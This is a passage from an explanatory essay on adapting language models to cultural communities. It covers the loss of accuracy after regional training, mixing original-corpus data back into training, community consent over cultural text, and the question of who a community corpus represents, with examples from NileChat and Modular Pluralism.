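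Sarvam-M's accuracy on 29 questions about Indian etiquette was 35 percent, compared with 61 percent for its starting model, even though regional training should have helped with this subject.

The usual remedy is to mix the new text with material like that in the original corpus. El Mekki and colleagues included English, French, mathematics and code for this reason. Adding this material lengthens training and reduces the share of the community's own text, so developers have to balance the two kinds of text.

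### Who controls the text and who speaks for the community

Developers usually include people's writing in large corpora without asking them. Agarwal and colleagues argue that communities should have authority over how others use their cultural knowledge, including the right to refuse. They suggest that universities and local organizations maintain small, regularly updated collections of examples and norms, and set the terms on which developers can use them.

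Collections of that size suit testing and fine-tuning better than pretraining, which needs far more text. A community's control over its writing is also hard to enforce after training, because developers can't reliably delete one group's writing from a finished model. A separate community model is easier to withdraw, which is a good reason to consider Modular Pluralism even where simple prompting scores just as well. But if a community refuses to contribute its writing, the model may learn about that community mainly from outsiders.

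Even when a community's representatives consent, someone still has to decide which texts belong in its corpus. NileChat's profiles each cover a whole country, either Egypt or Morocco. Most Egyptians are Muslim, so a model that learns to sound typically Egyptian could offer a Muslim blessing to a Coptic Christian in mourning. Even within a single church, the clergy probably publish more than other members do.

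Developers could train separate models for groups within a community, but *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that this is more complicated when people belong to several groups. It also warns that hateful groups could use the method to gain better representation. Agarwal and colleagues recommend combining national surveys with local workshops, which can reveal differences that a national average hides. A developer could also record what kind of author wrote each text and adjust the mixture when members object to the results. The members would still have to agree on how much weight to give the clergy, the young or people who have left the faith.
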